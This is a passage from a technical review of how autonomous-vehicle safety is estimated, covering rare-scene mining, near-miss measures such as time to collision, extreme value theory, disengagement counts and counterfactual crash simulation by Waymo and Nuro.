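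The simplest approach uses hand-written rules. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo used such rules to build a public dataset of rare scenes for end-to-end driving, in which a single system turns sensor data directly into driving actions. The rules use labels that software had already attached to the logs, such as the positions of other road users and map features. They detect events such as a road closure that changes the route, a cyclist losing control or a vehicle cutting aggressively across the car's lane. Waymo also used Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to search for unusual objects, and human reviewers removed scenes that were not rare enough.

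The dataset has 4,021 segments in 11 categories. Each lasts 20 seconds, for a total of about 22 hours, although the paper reports about 12. Xu and colleagues included a scene if it matched a rule or search and a reviewer agreed it was rare. They describe the scenes as occurring with a frequency below 0.03 percent. That figure comes from a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, and they did not use it as a cutoff. In the trial, the automated search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent, and reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, which left 0.03 percent of the total.

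Xu and colleagues compared Waymo's dataset with others by having Gemini score scenes for rarity from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged about 93, and the dataset scored above the others throughout. Learned scores can rank scenes that no rule describes. However, the instructions to Gemini combined rarity with complexity and risk, so a high-scoring scene may not be rare.

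Search rules can find only the kinds of events that someone anticipated, and they depend on the car's perception software. If the software fails to detect a row of cones, a rule based on cone detections will miss the segments in which the car is most likely to enter a closed lane.

#### Surprise

Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, search instead for behavior that a prediction model rated as unlikely. The standard measure, surprisal, is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to what then happened. It is above zero even when the most likely thing happens, and for a continuous quantity such as position it depends on how finely the analyst divides up the road. The researchers avoid both problems with a measure they call Residual Information:

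surprise = ln(probability of the most likely outcome / probability of the actual outcome)

Suppose the model assigns a 90 percent probability to a neighboring car staying in its lane and 1 percent to it cutting in. Staying scores zero, and cutting in scores ln(90/1), or about 4.5. If the driver had been signaling and the model had assigned 50 percent to staying and 45 percent to cutting in, cutting in would score ln(50/45), or about 0.1.

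A second measure, Antithesis, compares an earlier and a later prediction about the same future moment. It counts only outcomes that were unlikely in the earlier prediction and are more likely in the later one. Sudden braking changes a car's predicted position before it changes the actual position much, so Antithesis can detect some dangers sooner.

Traffic researchers often identify conflicts by how close two road users come in space or time, but cars can also come close during planned overtaking. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest also requiring surprise, which could remove many false alarms. They demonstrated their measures on two events, a cut-in and an abrupt stop, and did not resolve how to discard surprises that don't matter, such as a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road.

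The same idea can apply to the robotaxi's own driving. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Dinparastdjadid said that such models can flag improper driving in existing datasets. This might help find rare errors in ordinary situations, such as running a red light at an unremarkable junction. Running the light is improbable under a model of normal driving, but the method would miss the error if the log recorded the light as green.

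#### Text search

An engineer can also describe a scene in words and have software search the logs for it. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested this with 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 short logs. One method used CLIP, a neural network that converts images and text into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are similar when an image and a text match. Another used a language model to turn each description into a small program built from functions such as "turning" and "changing lanes", then ran the program on the recorded movements of road users.

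Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching logs that a method finds and the share of non-matching logs that it rejects, so guessing would score 50 percent. CLIP scored 51 percent and the programs scored 72 percent. CLIP did poorly because it compared the text with cropped images of one road user at a time, which show neither the surroundings nor the motion. The programs scored 81 percent when they ran on reference tracks instead of tracks from perception software, so a good part of their error came from perception.

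Language models also make mistakes in the programs they write, such as reversing who is in front of whom or setting limits so strict that nothing matches. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, ran each program on real logs and gave the model a summary of the results so it could correct the code. They also added functions that examine the images for details such as traffic lights and road surfaces. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes the programs and a vision-language model that filters out false positives.

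In the 2026 competition, the best balanced accuracy for whole logs was about 81 percent, which would be far too low for counting rare events. If 100 segments in a million matched a description, a search that was right 81 percent of the time on both matching and non-matching segments would find 81 of them and also return about 190,000 that didn't match.

#### Perceived and physical risk

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, rank scenes by multiplying perceived risk by physical risk. Perceived risk is a field ahead of the car that represents where a driver would sense danger. It fades with distance and toward the sides, and it reaches farther at higher speeds. Physical risk represents how bad a collision would be, and it rises with the other vehicle's kinetic energy and with the difference in velocity. Because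 the score is a product, a fast truck adds little to the score if it is outside the area where a driver would sense danger.

Calculating the score frame by frame is too slow for large logs, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict it from a short stretch of driving. They tested the network on FLUID, a dataset from busy intersections with about two conflicts a minute. It ranked a hazardous scene above a safe one 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for time headway, the time gap to the vehicle ahead. Of the network's 1,000 highest-ranked scenes, 799 were hazardous. Time headway did slightly better in the top 100, where 98 of its scenes were hazardous, compared with 95 of the network's.

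These figures would not hold for ordinary logs, where hazardous scenes are rare. Another measure in the same test ranked scenes no better than chance overall, yet 584 of its top 1,000 were hazardous, so more than half of the scenes in the test were probably hazardous. The score also depends on other road users, so a robotaxi that drove into an empty closed work zone would probably rank low.

### Why a mined dataset has no natural rate

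The number of scenes of one kind in a mined dataset depends on how often they occur, how many miles the search covered and how likely it was to select them. If dangerous debris and falling cyclists were equally common, but the search caught 90 percent of the debris and 10 percent of the cyclists, the dataset would contain nine debris scenes for every cyclist scene. Combining datasets mixes several selection methods. *UniUGP* (2025), for example, pools Waymo's dataset with five other collections, including DADA2000 and Lost and Found.

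Waymo's figure of 0.03 percent is therefore the share of miles that one particular search selected. Different search rules would have produced a different figure, and the true share of rare driving is higher than 0.03 percent if the search missed any. Failure counts on the dataset have the same limitation. If a new release mishandled 200 of the 4,021 scenes, nobody could convert that count into failures per mile without knowing how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.

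If analysts know each scene's probability of being selected, they can correct for uneven selection by weighting the scenes, so that one with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. Weighting cannot account for events that no rule or search could have selected, because their selection probability is zero.

Estimating a natural rate therefore requires a random sample of all the driving, reviewed without detectors, in addition to the mined scenes. A company that keeps only the scenes its detectors flagged to save storage can't draw that sample later.

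## What near misses reveal about crash risk

Near misses are attractive for estimating crash risk because they are much more common than crashes. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, a US government project from 2006, found about 30 near-crashes for every crash, as Antonsson (2024) recounts in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*. At that ratio, a fleet could estimate its near-crash rate in about a thirtieth of the distance it needs to estimate its crash rate equally well. To convert the near-crash rate into a crash rate, however, engineers must make assumptions about how the two are related, and most of the evidence for those assumptions comes from human drivers.

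### Measuring a close call

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity observed without a crash and used as a sign of crash risk. John Hayward introduced one of the best known, time to collision (TTC), in 1972. It is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and path. For one car behind another in a lane,

TTC = gap / closing speed

When vehicles meet at an angle, researchers measure the gap between their outlines along the direction of relative motion. They usually keep the lowest time to collision from each encounter, and a common cutoff for a serious conflict is 1.5 seconds.

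Post-encroachment time (PET) applies when two road users pass through the same spot:

PET = time the second arrives − time the first leaves

If a cyclist clears a crossing point and a robotaxi reaches it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.8 seconds. Calculating PET requires no assumptions about speed or direction, so it is easy to measure from video. But if the robotaxi brakes hard and arrives three seconds after the cyclist, the three-second PET makes the encounter look safe.

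Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the one behind has to lose all of its closing speed within the gap:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

The hard-braking rate needs only an accelerometer and a mileage count:

hard-braking rate = number of braking events above a set deceleration / miles driven

The 100-Car study used 0.5 g, or about 4.9 m/s², as a guide to what counts as a rapid evasive maneuver.

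Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 20 m/s (45 mph) when a van doing 15 m/s cuts in 7 meters ahead. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so the TTC is 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. The required deceleration is 5²/(2 × 7) = 1.8 m/s², which is ordinary braking. Later, at the same speed, the robotaxi meets a truck that has pulled out and stopped across the lane 40 meters ahead.

| | Van cuts in | Truck blocks the lane |
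|---|---|---|
| Gap | 7 m | 40 m |
| Closing speed | 5 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Time to collision | 1.4 s | 2.0 s |
| Required deceleration | 1.8 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| Required deceleration after a half-second delay | 2.8 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |

A TTC cutoff of 1.5 seconds counts only the van as a serious conflict, while a required-deceleration cutoff of 0.5 g counts only the truck. The truck is the greater danger, because without braking the impact would be at 45 mph, compared with 11 mph for the van, and a wet road may not allow the required braking of 6.7 m/s². The two measures give different results because required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at the same TTC, a faster approach needs harder braking.

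Antonsson, whose company sells a rival measure, makes a similar objection to TTC. He also criticizes hard-braking counts, because an accelerometer can't detect other road users. Braking hard for a child who runs into the road may be good driving, and an inattentive driver can collide without braking hard. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) presents hard braking as a validated indicator of crash risk on road segments. Road segments are easier to judge than individual drivers, because a segment's count averages over many drivers. An ADS developer could also lower its hard-braking rate by making the software less likely to brake.

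Most of these measures cover two vehicles at a time. Xiong and colleagues warn that such measures can miss dangers involving several road users. If the robotaxi brakes moderately for the van and the car behind has to brake hard, an analysis of only the robotaxi and the van would miss the worse conflict.

### Three premises

Inferring crash risk from near misses assumes that near misses and crashes share causes, that severity forms a continuum from mild encounters to contact, and that the relationship measured in human drivers also holds for an automated driving system.

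Near misses and crashes share some causes. A late reaction to a cut-in can end in either, depending on a few meters of distance. But the 100-Car study defined a near-crash as an event that required a rapid evasive maneuver, so someone must have noticed the danger. Crashes in which nobody reacts, such as when perception software never detects the obstacle, have fewer counterparts among near-crashes. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) point out in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* that most near-miss studies also consider only pairs of vehicles and ignore curbs, medians and barriers, which are involved in a large share of severe crashes where a vehicle leaves the road.

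The statistical methods extrapolate from close calls to collisions, so they depend on a continuum between the two. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the assumption that behavior is "sufficiently smooth to enable extrapolation to unobserved levels." Human reaction times vary, so the margins people leave tend to spread out smoothly, but software that follows fixed rules may repeatedly leave the same few margins.

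*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) reports such a pattern in simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds. With a standard rule-based driver model, the lowest TTCs fell into separate clusters, and the resulting crash predictions were all either zero or statistically invalid. A second rule-based model had the same problem. Earlier studies got usable predictions after adjusting such models to local traffic, so the clusters aren't inevitable, but an ADS that enforces fixed safety margins could also produce them.

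The weakest assumption is that near misses relate to crashes for an ADS as they do for human drivers. The table shows invented figures for three drivers over a million cut-ins each, with crashes predicted from the human ratio of 30 near misses per crash.

| Driver | Near misses | Predicted crashes | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| ADS that brakes late but reliably | 30,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
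| ADS that keeps its distance until it fails completely | 30 | 1 | 20 |

The late-braking ADS is designed to stop close to the vehicle ahead, perhaps because its makers wanted a smoother ride, and it almost never misjudges the stop. Using the human ratio to estimate its crashes from its near misses gives a figure a thousand times too high. Late braking may still cause harm by alarming other drivers into swerving, and it leaves less room to stop on a patch of ice. The other ADS keeps a generous gap from vehicles it detects but doesn't brake at all for those it fails to detect. A ranking by near misses would make it look like the safest of the three, even though it crashes most often.

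One case in the Leeds simulations resembles the complete failure. Alongside the rule-based drivers, the researchers ran a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Its times to collision were distributed much like those measured at real intersections. At one of the five sites, its annualized crash rate corresponds to 27 crashes in five simulated hours, while police had recorded eight crashes there in three years. The model had no crashes at three other sites.

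Liu, Prato and Markkula attribute this to the training data, which contained many conflicts but few crashes. The model had apparently learned how people get into close calls and recover from them, but not how rarely they fail to recover. Some of the crashes may be artifacts of the simulator, which had to run each hour as 360 short segments. Even so, realistic near misses don't guarantee a realistic crash rate, and an ADS trained on human driving could have the same defect.

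Engineers can partly work around both problems. For an ADS that brakes late, they can study the spread of its own margins instead of applying a human ratio. For one that fails without warning, they can count its errors even when no other road user was close, such as when it ran a red light at an empty junction.

### Extreme value theory

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counts of near misses do not by themselves estimate how likely a crash is. Extreme value theory can estimate this from near misses because it estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. For example, if encounters become much rarer as time to collision falls from 1.5 seconds to 0.5, then a crash, where it reaches zero, should be very rare. The method doesn't need crash records, but they are useful for checking its estimates.

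Analysts first reverse the sign of TTC so that higher values are more dangerous. A TTC of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, and contact is at zero. They then select the extremes in one of two ways. With block maxima, they divide the data into blocks, such as 20 minutes of traffic, and keep only the most dangerous value from each. With threshold exceedances, they keep every encounter more dangerous than a threshold u.

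The threshold method uses more of the data, but the result can depend heavily on the threshold, u. If u is low enough to include ordinary encounters, the theory no longer applies and the estimate is biased, while too strict a threshold leaves few encounters and makes the estimate unstable. Anis, Zhou and Lord chose blocks partly to avoid choosing a threshold, and partly because successive readings from the same encounter aren't independent. Choosing a block length involves a similar tradeoff.

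The next step is to fit a curve to the extremes. For threshold exceedances it is the generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an encounter already past the threshold goes at least y further is

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how widely values spread beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail decays. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite value. Block maxima follow the related generalized extreme value distribution, which has a location μ in place of the threshold.

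Finally, the analyst extends the curve to contact. Since u is negative, the distance from the threshold to zero is −u, and

R = P(contact, given an exceedance) = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

expected crashes per year = exceedances per year × R

With block maxima, the probability of contact in a block is 1 − exp{−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ)}. The analyst multiplies this probability by the number of blocks in a year.

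Suppose the threshold is a TTC of 1.5 seconds, σ is 0.4 and ξ is −0.2. Then R is (1 − 0.75)^5, or about one in 1,000, so a fleet with 1,000 exceedances a year should expect about one crash. If ξ is −0.25 instead, R falls to one in 65,000. At −0.3, the tail ends at a TTC of 0.17 seconds and the predicted number of crashes is zero. A few dozen near misses are too few to distinguish reliably between these values of ξ, so a prediction of zero may mean only that the fitted tail ended slightly above a TTC of zero.

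### Predictions against recorded crashes

The most informative check uses real traffic. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 11 hours of video from three intersections in Surrey, Canada, and compares its predictions with rear-end crashes in insurance records from 2013 to 2015. It counts a pair of vehicles as a conflict if their post-encroachment time (PET) was below 4 seconds.

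The sample sizes are inconsistent. The text reports 3,310 conflicts and 43 crashes, but the figures for the three sites add up to 1,920 conflicts and 25 crashes. The lower crash total matches the observed rates in the comparison, but the higher conflict total is more plausible because, at two sites, the model classified more conflicts as extreme than the site figures list in total.

The researchers compared several ways to set the threshold. The most common is to read it off diagnostic plots. Quantile regression lets it vary with traffic conditions. Their own method, which they tried in five versions, estimates it together with the rest of the model. The table shows annual crashes, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

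| | 72 Ave and 128 St | 72 Ave and 132 St | Fraser Hwy and 168 St |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 4.7 (2.6–7.8) | 0.3 (0–1.9) | 3.3 (1.6–6.1) |
| Threshold estimated by the best-fitting model | 5.3 (0–52) | 0.0 (0–2.1) | 3.5 (0–38) |
| Threshold read from plots | 23.8 (0.5–390) | 0.2 (0–257) | 357 (25–1,268) |
| Threshold from quantile regression | 44.1 (9.7–174) | 6.5 (0–67) | 199 (47–648) |

At Fraser Highway, the model using the plotted threshold of 0.9 seconds predicted 357 crashes a year, while the model that estimated a threshold of about 1.6 seconds predicted 3.5. The models differ in other ways too, but an analyst without crash records would have had no obvious reason to reject the plots.

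The best-fitting model's predictions are close to the observed crash rates, but there are reasons for caution. At the two busier sites, its intervals are wide enough to include both no crashes and ten times the observed number. It also treated more than half of all conflicts as extreme, which is hard to reconcile with a theory about the tails of a distribution. And models that fit the near misses better didn't reliably predict crashes better. The version with the second-best fit predicted 131 crashes a year at Fraser Highway, while one that fit much worse predicted 3.7.

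The Leeds study used simulated conflicts, so it tests the simulator as well as the theory. Liu, Prato and Markkula simulated five hours of traffic at each of five intersections and compared the predicted crash rates with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, the machine-learning model's predictions fell within the 95 percent interval of the observed rate at all five sites. At the site with the most crashes, the prediction was 4.25 a year and police recorded 2.67. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, the predictions fell within the interval at only three sites, and the prediction for one intersection dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01.

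Matching all five sites is weaker evidence than it sounds. The sites had only 17 recorded crashes among them, so the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every site would also have fallen within all five intervals. The printed formula also leaves out the number of exceedances, as though each observation period contained only one. The published parameters for the pooled data roughly reproduce the published predictions without that number. Including it would raise every nonzero prediction, probably by a large factor, so the match with police records may be partly luck.

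### Applications to data from automated cars

An automated car's sensors track the vehicles around it, so its logs are a good source of near misses. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used Waymo's public data from six locations in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Because the recordings last only 20 seconds, the researchers treated each pair of vehicles in conflict as a block and kept its lowest time to collision if it was below 3 seconds. This gave them 422 extremes, between 45 and 108 per location. Including the vehicles' speed and acceleration in a model of these extremes improved its statistical fit by 6 to 11 percent on a standard criterion.

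At four of the six locations, the lowest TTC was 0.1 seconds, the smallest value the researchers allowed. A TTC that short would normally leave no time to avoid a crash, so some of these readings probably came from errors in the calculation, which represented each vehicle's shape by a single radius based on its length and width. Such errors matter because the most extreme values strongly influence the fitted tail.

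The 2025 study by Anis, Zhou and Lord replaced the simplified shapes with rectangles and included near misses with curbs and medians. It applied block maxima to data from 28 sites on one Miami boulevard, taken from Argoverse 2, another public dataset recorded by automated cars. For encounters between vehicles, the model ranked a risky case above a safer one 89 percent of the time on road segments and 82 percent at intersections. For encounters with curbs and medians, the figures were 79 and 75 percent. However, the study defines crash risk as the probability that TTC falls below a critical value, so these figures show how well the model predicts close encounters, not crashes.

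Both studies estimate the risk in traffic around an automated car, including encounters between two human drivers. To estimate the ADS's own crash rate, an analyst would have to keep only the encounters that involved a single release of the ADS. Each location already had few extremes, so this would require far more driving than either study used.

In their review *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) consider extreme value analysis one of the more promising ways to reduce test driving. They cite studies by Åsljung and colleagues that applied it to ordinary driving data. The predicted collision rates agreed with traffic statistics, and estimating them took much less driving than counting crashes would, but the predictions depended heavily on the choice of surrogate measure. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues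 conclude that none of the alternatives they examined can fully replace road testing.

### Disengagements

When a company tests an ADS with a safety driver, the driver can take over before a near miss develops. Under California's rules, as Antonsson quotes them, this counts as a disengagement if the driver had to take immediate control for safety. A disengagement also occurs when the technology detects its own failure or when a driverless car has to leave autonomous mode for safety. Companies testing in the state had to report disengagements every year, and people often compared companies by disengagements per mile.

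The disengagement rate depends heavily on the safety driver's judgment and the company's instructions. Suppose two companies test identical software that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. Drivers at the first company take over at the slightest doubt, so they catch every mistake but also intervene nine times per 10,000 miles when the car would have coped. Drivers at the second company take over only when somebody is in the car's path, which happens in half of its mistakes. The first company reports 20 times as many disengagements as the second.

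The choice of route affects disengagement rates just as much. A company that moves its testing from quiet suburbs to a crowded city center will probably see its rate rise even if the software is improving. Disengagements can also have causes unrelated to driving behavior, and a driver who doesn't notice a mistake won't report it.

A takeover also prevents engineers from observing the most important outcome, what the car would have done next, although they can estimate it in simulation. Each takeover is still worth reviewing as a possible sign of a hazard. A company's falling takeover rate could indicate progress if its drivers, their instructions and its routes stayed the same, but a company usually changes its routes as its software improves.

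## How simulation estimates what would have happened in a conflict

Counterfactual simulation estimates what an ADS would have done if a safety driver hadn't taken over. Engineers start a virtual copy of the car at the moment before the takeover and leave the ADS in control. They also use the method to put an ADS, or a model of a human driver, into conflicts that happened to other people. The results depend heavily on how the other simulated road users behave.

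### Rerunning a takeover

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo reran takeovers in simulation. The simulator starts the car with the position, heading, speed and acceleration it had just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version that was running at the time and calculates the path the car would have taken. It then checks whether that path overlaps the recorded position of any other road user.

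An overlap between vehicles in the simulation doesn't always mean they would have crashed. Suppose the ADS starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes speed. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind drives through it, because its driver had no reason to brake in the real drive. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded movement with a model of how a person would respond, which includes a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving. If the vehicles still collide, engineers estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

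This procedure corrects false crashes better than false escapes because Waymo applied the human model only where the recorded paths overlapped. If the safety driver swerved and a van driver braked in response, the van would also brake in the simulation, even though the simulated car had not swerved.

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers in 2019, and another 65,000 miles without them by September 2020. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no contact when simulated as if the driver had not intervened. The rest, together with the real contacts, made 47 events, 18 actual and 29 simulated. The simulations suggest that safety drivers fully prevented 27 of the 47, or 57 percent. The other two simulated events were real collisions that would have been worse without the takeover, and counting them as prevented would raise the share to 62 percent.

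The percentage also depends on the type of crash. Of the 15 angled collisions, which typically happen at intersections, 14 were simulated, whereas 14 of the 16 rear-end collisions were real. In all 14 of those real collisions, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. The total includes trivial contacts, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. These results describe software from 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest.

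In one simulated crash, a driver was heading the wrong way at night. The ADS stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The engineers assumed that the other driver was impaired or tired and would do nothing to avoid the crash. If they had assumed an alert driver, the crash might not have been counted in the total. Waymo's models gave one fixed response to each situation, and Schwall and colleagues suggest that using a range of possible responses would improve them.

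### Fractional collisions

*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, developed at Nuro, which makes automated driving systems. If half of all drivers would crash in a conflict, the method counts that conflict as half a collision.

Software sorts each conflict between two road users into one of 32 types and identifies the initiator and the responder, and people check the results. The next step is to find the point of reaction, the earliest moment when the responder could have recognized the conflict. For a car approaching a cyclist who fails to stop at an intersection, this is the first moment when the cyclist is both visible and past the stop line. Using the moment when the cyclist first came into view would make the simulated driver brake before there was any sign of a conflict.

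The simulator then runs the conflict with many different reaction times and, less importantly, braking strengths. Nuro took the probabilities of these responses from published research and its own logs. These probabilities vary with the type of conflict and road user.

Each simulated crash receives a severity. For vehicles, this depends on delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact. If a car hits a stationary car of the same weight at 20 mph and they don't rebound, each has a delta-v of 10 mph. If it hits a stationary truck five times as heavy, the car's delta-v is about 17 mph. For pedestrians and cyclists, Nuro uses the speed of contact.

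| Severity | Between vehicles (delta-v) | Pedestrian or cyclist (contact speed) |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | Below 6 mph | Below 5 mph |
| Injury | 6 to 20 mph | 5 to 15 mph |
| More serious injury | Above 20 mph | Above 15 mph |

In Nuro's example, the conflict with the cyclist has a 20 percent chance of injury, a 30 percent chance of property damage and a 50 percent chance of no collision. It therefore counts as 0.2 injury collisions and 0.3 property-damage collisions, or 0.5 collisions in total.

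Some invented figures show how reaction times can produce this result. Suppose the car is moving at 4 m/s (9 mph), the cyclist is 6 meters ahead, and the driver brakes at 4 m/s². If v is the car's speed, a the braking, d the distance and t the reaction time, then

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

A negative number under the root means the car stops in time. If the car reaches the cyclist before the driver brakes, the impact speed is v.

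| Driver starts to brake | Speed of contact | Share of drivers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1.0 seconds | None | 50% | No collision |
| After 1.0 to 1.16 seconds | Up to 5 mph | 30% | Property damage |
| Later | 5 to 9 mph | 20% | Injury |

A delay of 0.16 seconds separates a clean stop from an injury, which helps explain why Nuro varies reaction time more than anything else. A model with a single reaction time of 0.9 seconds would record no crash, and one with 1.2 seconds would record an injury. Fractions avoid this all-or-nothing result, so engineers can learn more from a small number of conflicts. Engineers still need driving data to determine how often such conflicts arise.

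#### What the 1 percent agreement validates

Nuro tested the method on 316 recorded events involving human drivers. SHRP2, a US study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with recording equipment, supplied 82 of them, and the dashcam company Nexar supplied the rest. Roy-Singh and colleagues report that the predicted number of collisions was within 1 percent of the actual number. The table compares their predictions with the real outcomes and with a model in which the responder never brakes. This comparison includes 168 Nexar events, after exclusions for poor reconstruction and other reasons.

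| Events | Actual collisions | Fractional collisions | If no responder braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, 17 with a collision | 17 | 12.6 | 17 |
| SHRP2, 65 without | 0 | 4.6 | 17 |
| SHRP2, all 82 | 17 | 17.2 | 34 |
| Nexar, all 168 | 131 | 78.7 | 141 |

The 1 percent figure applies only to the SHRP2 total, where an underestimate for the collisions offsets an overestimate for the other events. Some error in both directions is expected, because people who crashed had probably reacted more slowly than most drivers would, and some of those who escaped had reacted faster.

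The two balance only if the sample has the right mix of events. Nuro chose about four events without a collision for each collision, but its search of SHRP2 had found about 15 near-collisions for each collision. If Nuro had kept that ratio, and the extra events had scored like the 65 it chose, the method would have predicted about 30 collisions instead of 17. The Nexar prediction was 40 percent too low, which Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute partly to a sample that was mostly collisions.

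With only 17 collisions, chance alone gives a margin of error of about eight either way, so the close agreement is partly luck. The severities matched less well than the total. The method predicted about two collisions in the most serious class, which had none, and about three in the mildest, which had seven.

The test gives some support to Nuro's model of how people respond, which came much closer to the SHRP2 total than the assumption that nobody brakes did. But none of the responders in the sample were cyclists. The test also can't show whether the simulator reproduces Nuro's cars accurately or how often those cars start conflicts.

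#### Results for Nuro's software

Nuro then put its ADS in the responder's place in 205 of the reconstructed events. The ADS had 26 collisions, compared with 103 for the original drivers and 68.4 for the modeled human. Many of the events were in the sample only because the original drivers had crashed, so comparing the ADS with those drivers overstates its advantage. The modeled human is a fairer comparison, and the ADS had 62 percent fewer collisions than that model.

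The company also reran 250,000 miles of logs with a newer release. Other road users started 376 conflicts, and in 13 of them the modeled human had a less severe expected outcome than the ADS. In one of those 13, a car changed lanes into the ADS's path and the ADS had a minor collision, although 56 percent of the modeled drivers avoided contact.

The ADS started six conflicts with some risk of a collision. In one, it turned right onto a road where traffic had stopped for a school bus, then stopped again for no reason in front of an approaching car. The modeled driver of that car avoided a crash 91.5 percent of the time and had an injury collision the other 8.5 percent.

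The six conflicts added up to 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 property-damage collisions. That would be 1.6 injury collisions per million miles, but six conflicts are too few for a reliable rate. Nuro also accepts that the method can exaggerate these risks, since it wants to miss as few problems as possible. The scores are better suited to deciding what to fix first than to estimating collision rates.

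### How an attentive human would respond

Some crashes are unavoidable, so engineers judge how the ADS drove in a simulated crash by comparing it with a reference driver, a model of a competent, attentive human in the same conflict. Waymo's model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict."

Older models used fixed reaction times, such as 1.25 seconds for a driver who sees brake lights. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that the same brake lights can mean different things. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to slow down, so its brake lights don't require an emergency response. On an open freeway, they would surprise the driver. Engström and colleagues measure reaction time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected.

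The driver then needs time to become convinced of the danger. The model represents this with the ramp-up time, which runs from the first surprising evidence to the point where the evidence is conclusive. For a car ahead, that is when its image in the driver's view widens by 0.05 radians per second. Fitting a straight line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2 gave

response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

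In the previous section's example, a truck blocks the lane 40 meters ahead of a robotaxi traveling at 20 m/s (45 mph). If the danger is obvious at once, the ramp-up time is zero and NIEON responds after 0.63 seconds. Under Waymo's braking model, described below, the car would then stop about half a meter short of the truck. If the evidence takes half a second to build up, NIEON responds after 0.87 seconds, and the car hits the truck at about 19 mph if it doesn't swerve.

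Small timing errors can therefore change whether a crash counts as avoidable. For the 36 events, two people marked the times by hand from video and discussed only disagreements of 0.3 seconds or more. An error that large could change the result from the half-meter escape to a collision.

The formula also predicted average response times in four driving-simulator experiments, explaining 62 percent of the variation between the averages. It was least accurate for the slowest average, predicting 2.4 seconds when drivers took 3.2, but a fixed response time of 1.25 seconds would have been much further off. Individual response times are harder to predict, and in the original 36 events ramp-up time explained only about 30 percent of their variation. Engström and colleagues also left out five events in which the driver never responded, so the model can't represent someone who looks at the danger and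 fails to notice it.

Hand-marking is slow, but software could replace it by measuring surprise with a prediction model, as Dinparastdjadid and colleagues do. In a demonstration by Engström and colleagues, surprise accumulated as another car cut in, and the simulated driver responded once the total crossed a threshold.

NIEON's evasive maneuvers come from *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. In 0.28 seconds, NIEON's braking builds up to 8.3 m/s², close to the limit of what tires can do on a dry road. The simulator runs each conflict with braking alone, with braking and a left swerve, and with braking and a right swerve. It rejects swerves that leave the road and keeps the best result. This makes the standard more demanding, because a real driver has to choose without knowing how each option will turn out.

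### Testing the ADS against the reference driver

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe how Waymo tests a candidate release and NIEON in the same simulated conflicts. In each conflict, another road user does something unexpected, such as jumping from the back of a delivery truck into the car's path. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios, sorted into 35 groups by the kind of conflict and who was involved.

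To pass, the release must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each group, in all vehicle conflicts combined, and in all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. Waymo gives NIEON a faster response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the test stricter there.

Injury-risk models identify the serious-injury events. These models are curves fitted to data from past crashes, and they give the probability of an injury of a given severity. For a crash between vehicles, the probability depends on delta-v and the direction of the force. For pedestrians and cyclists, it depends on the impact speed. "Serious" means level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

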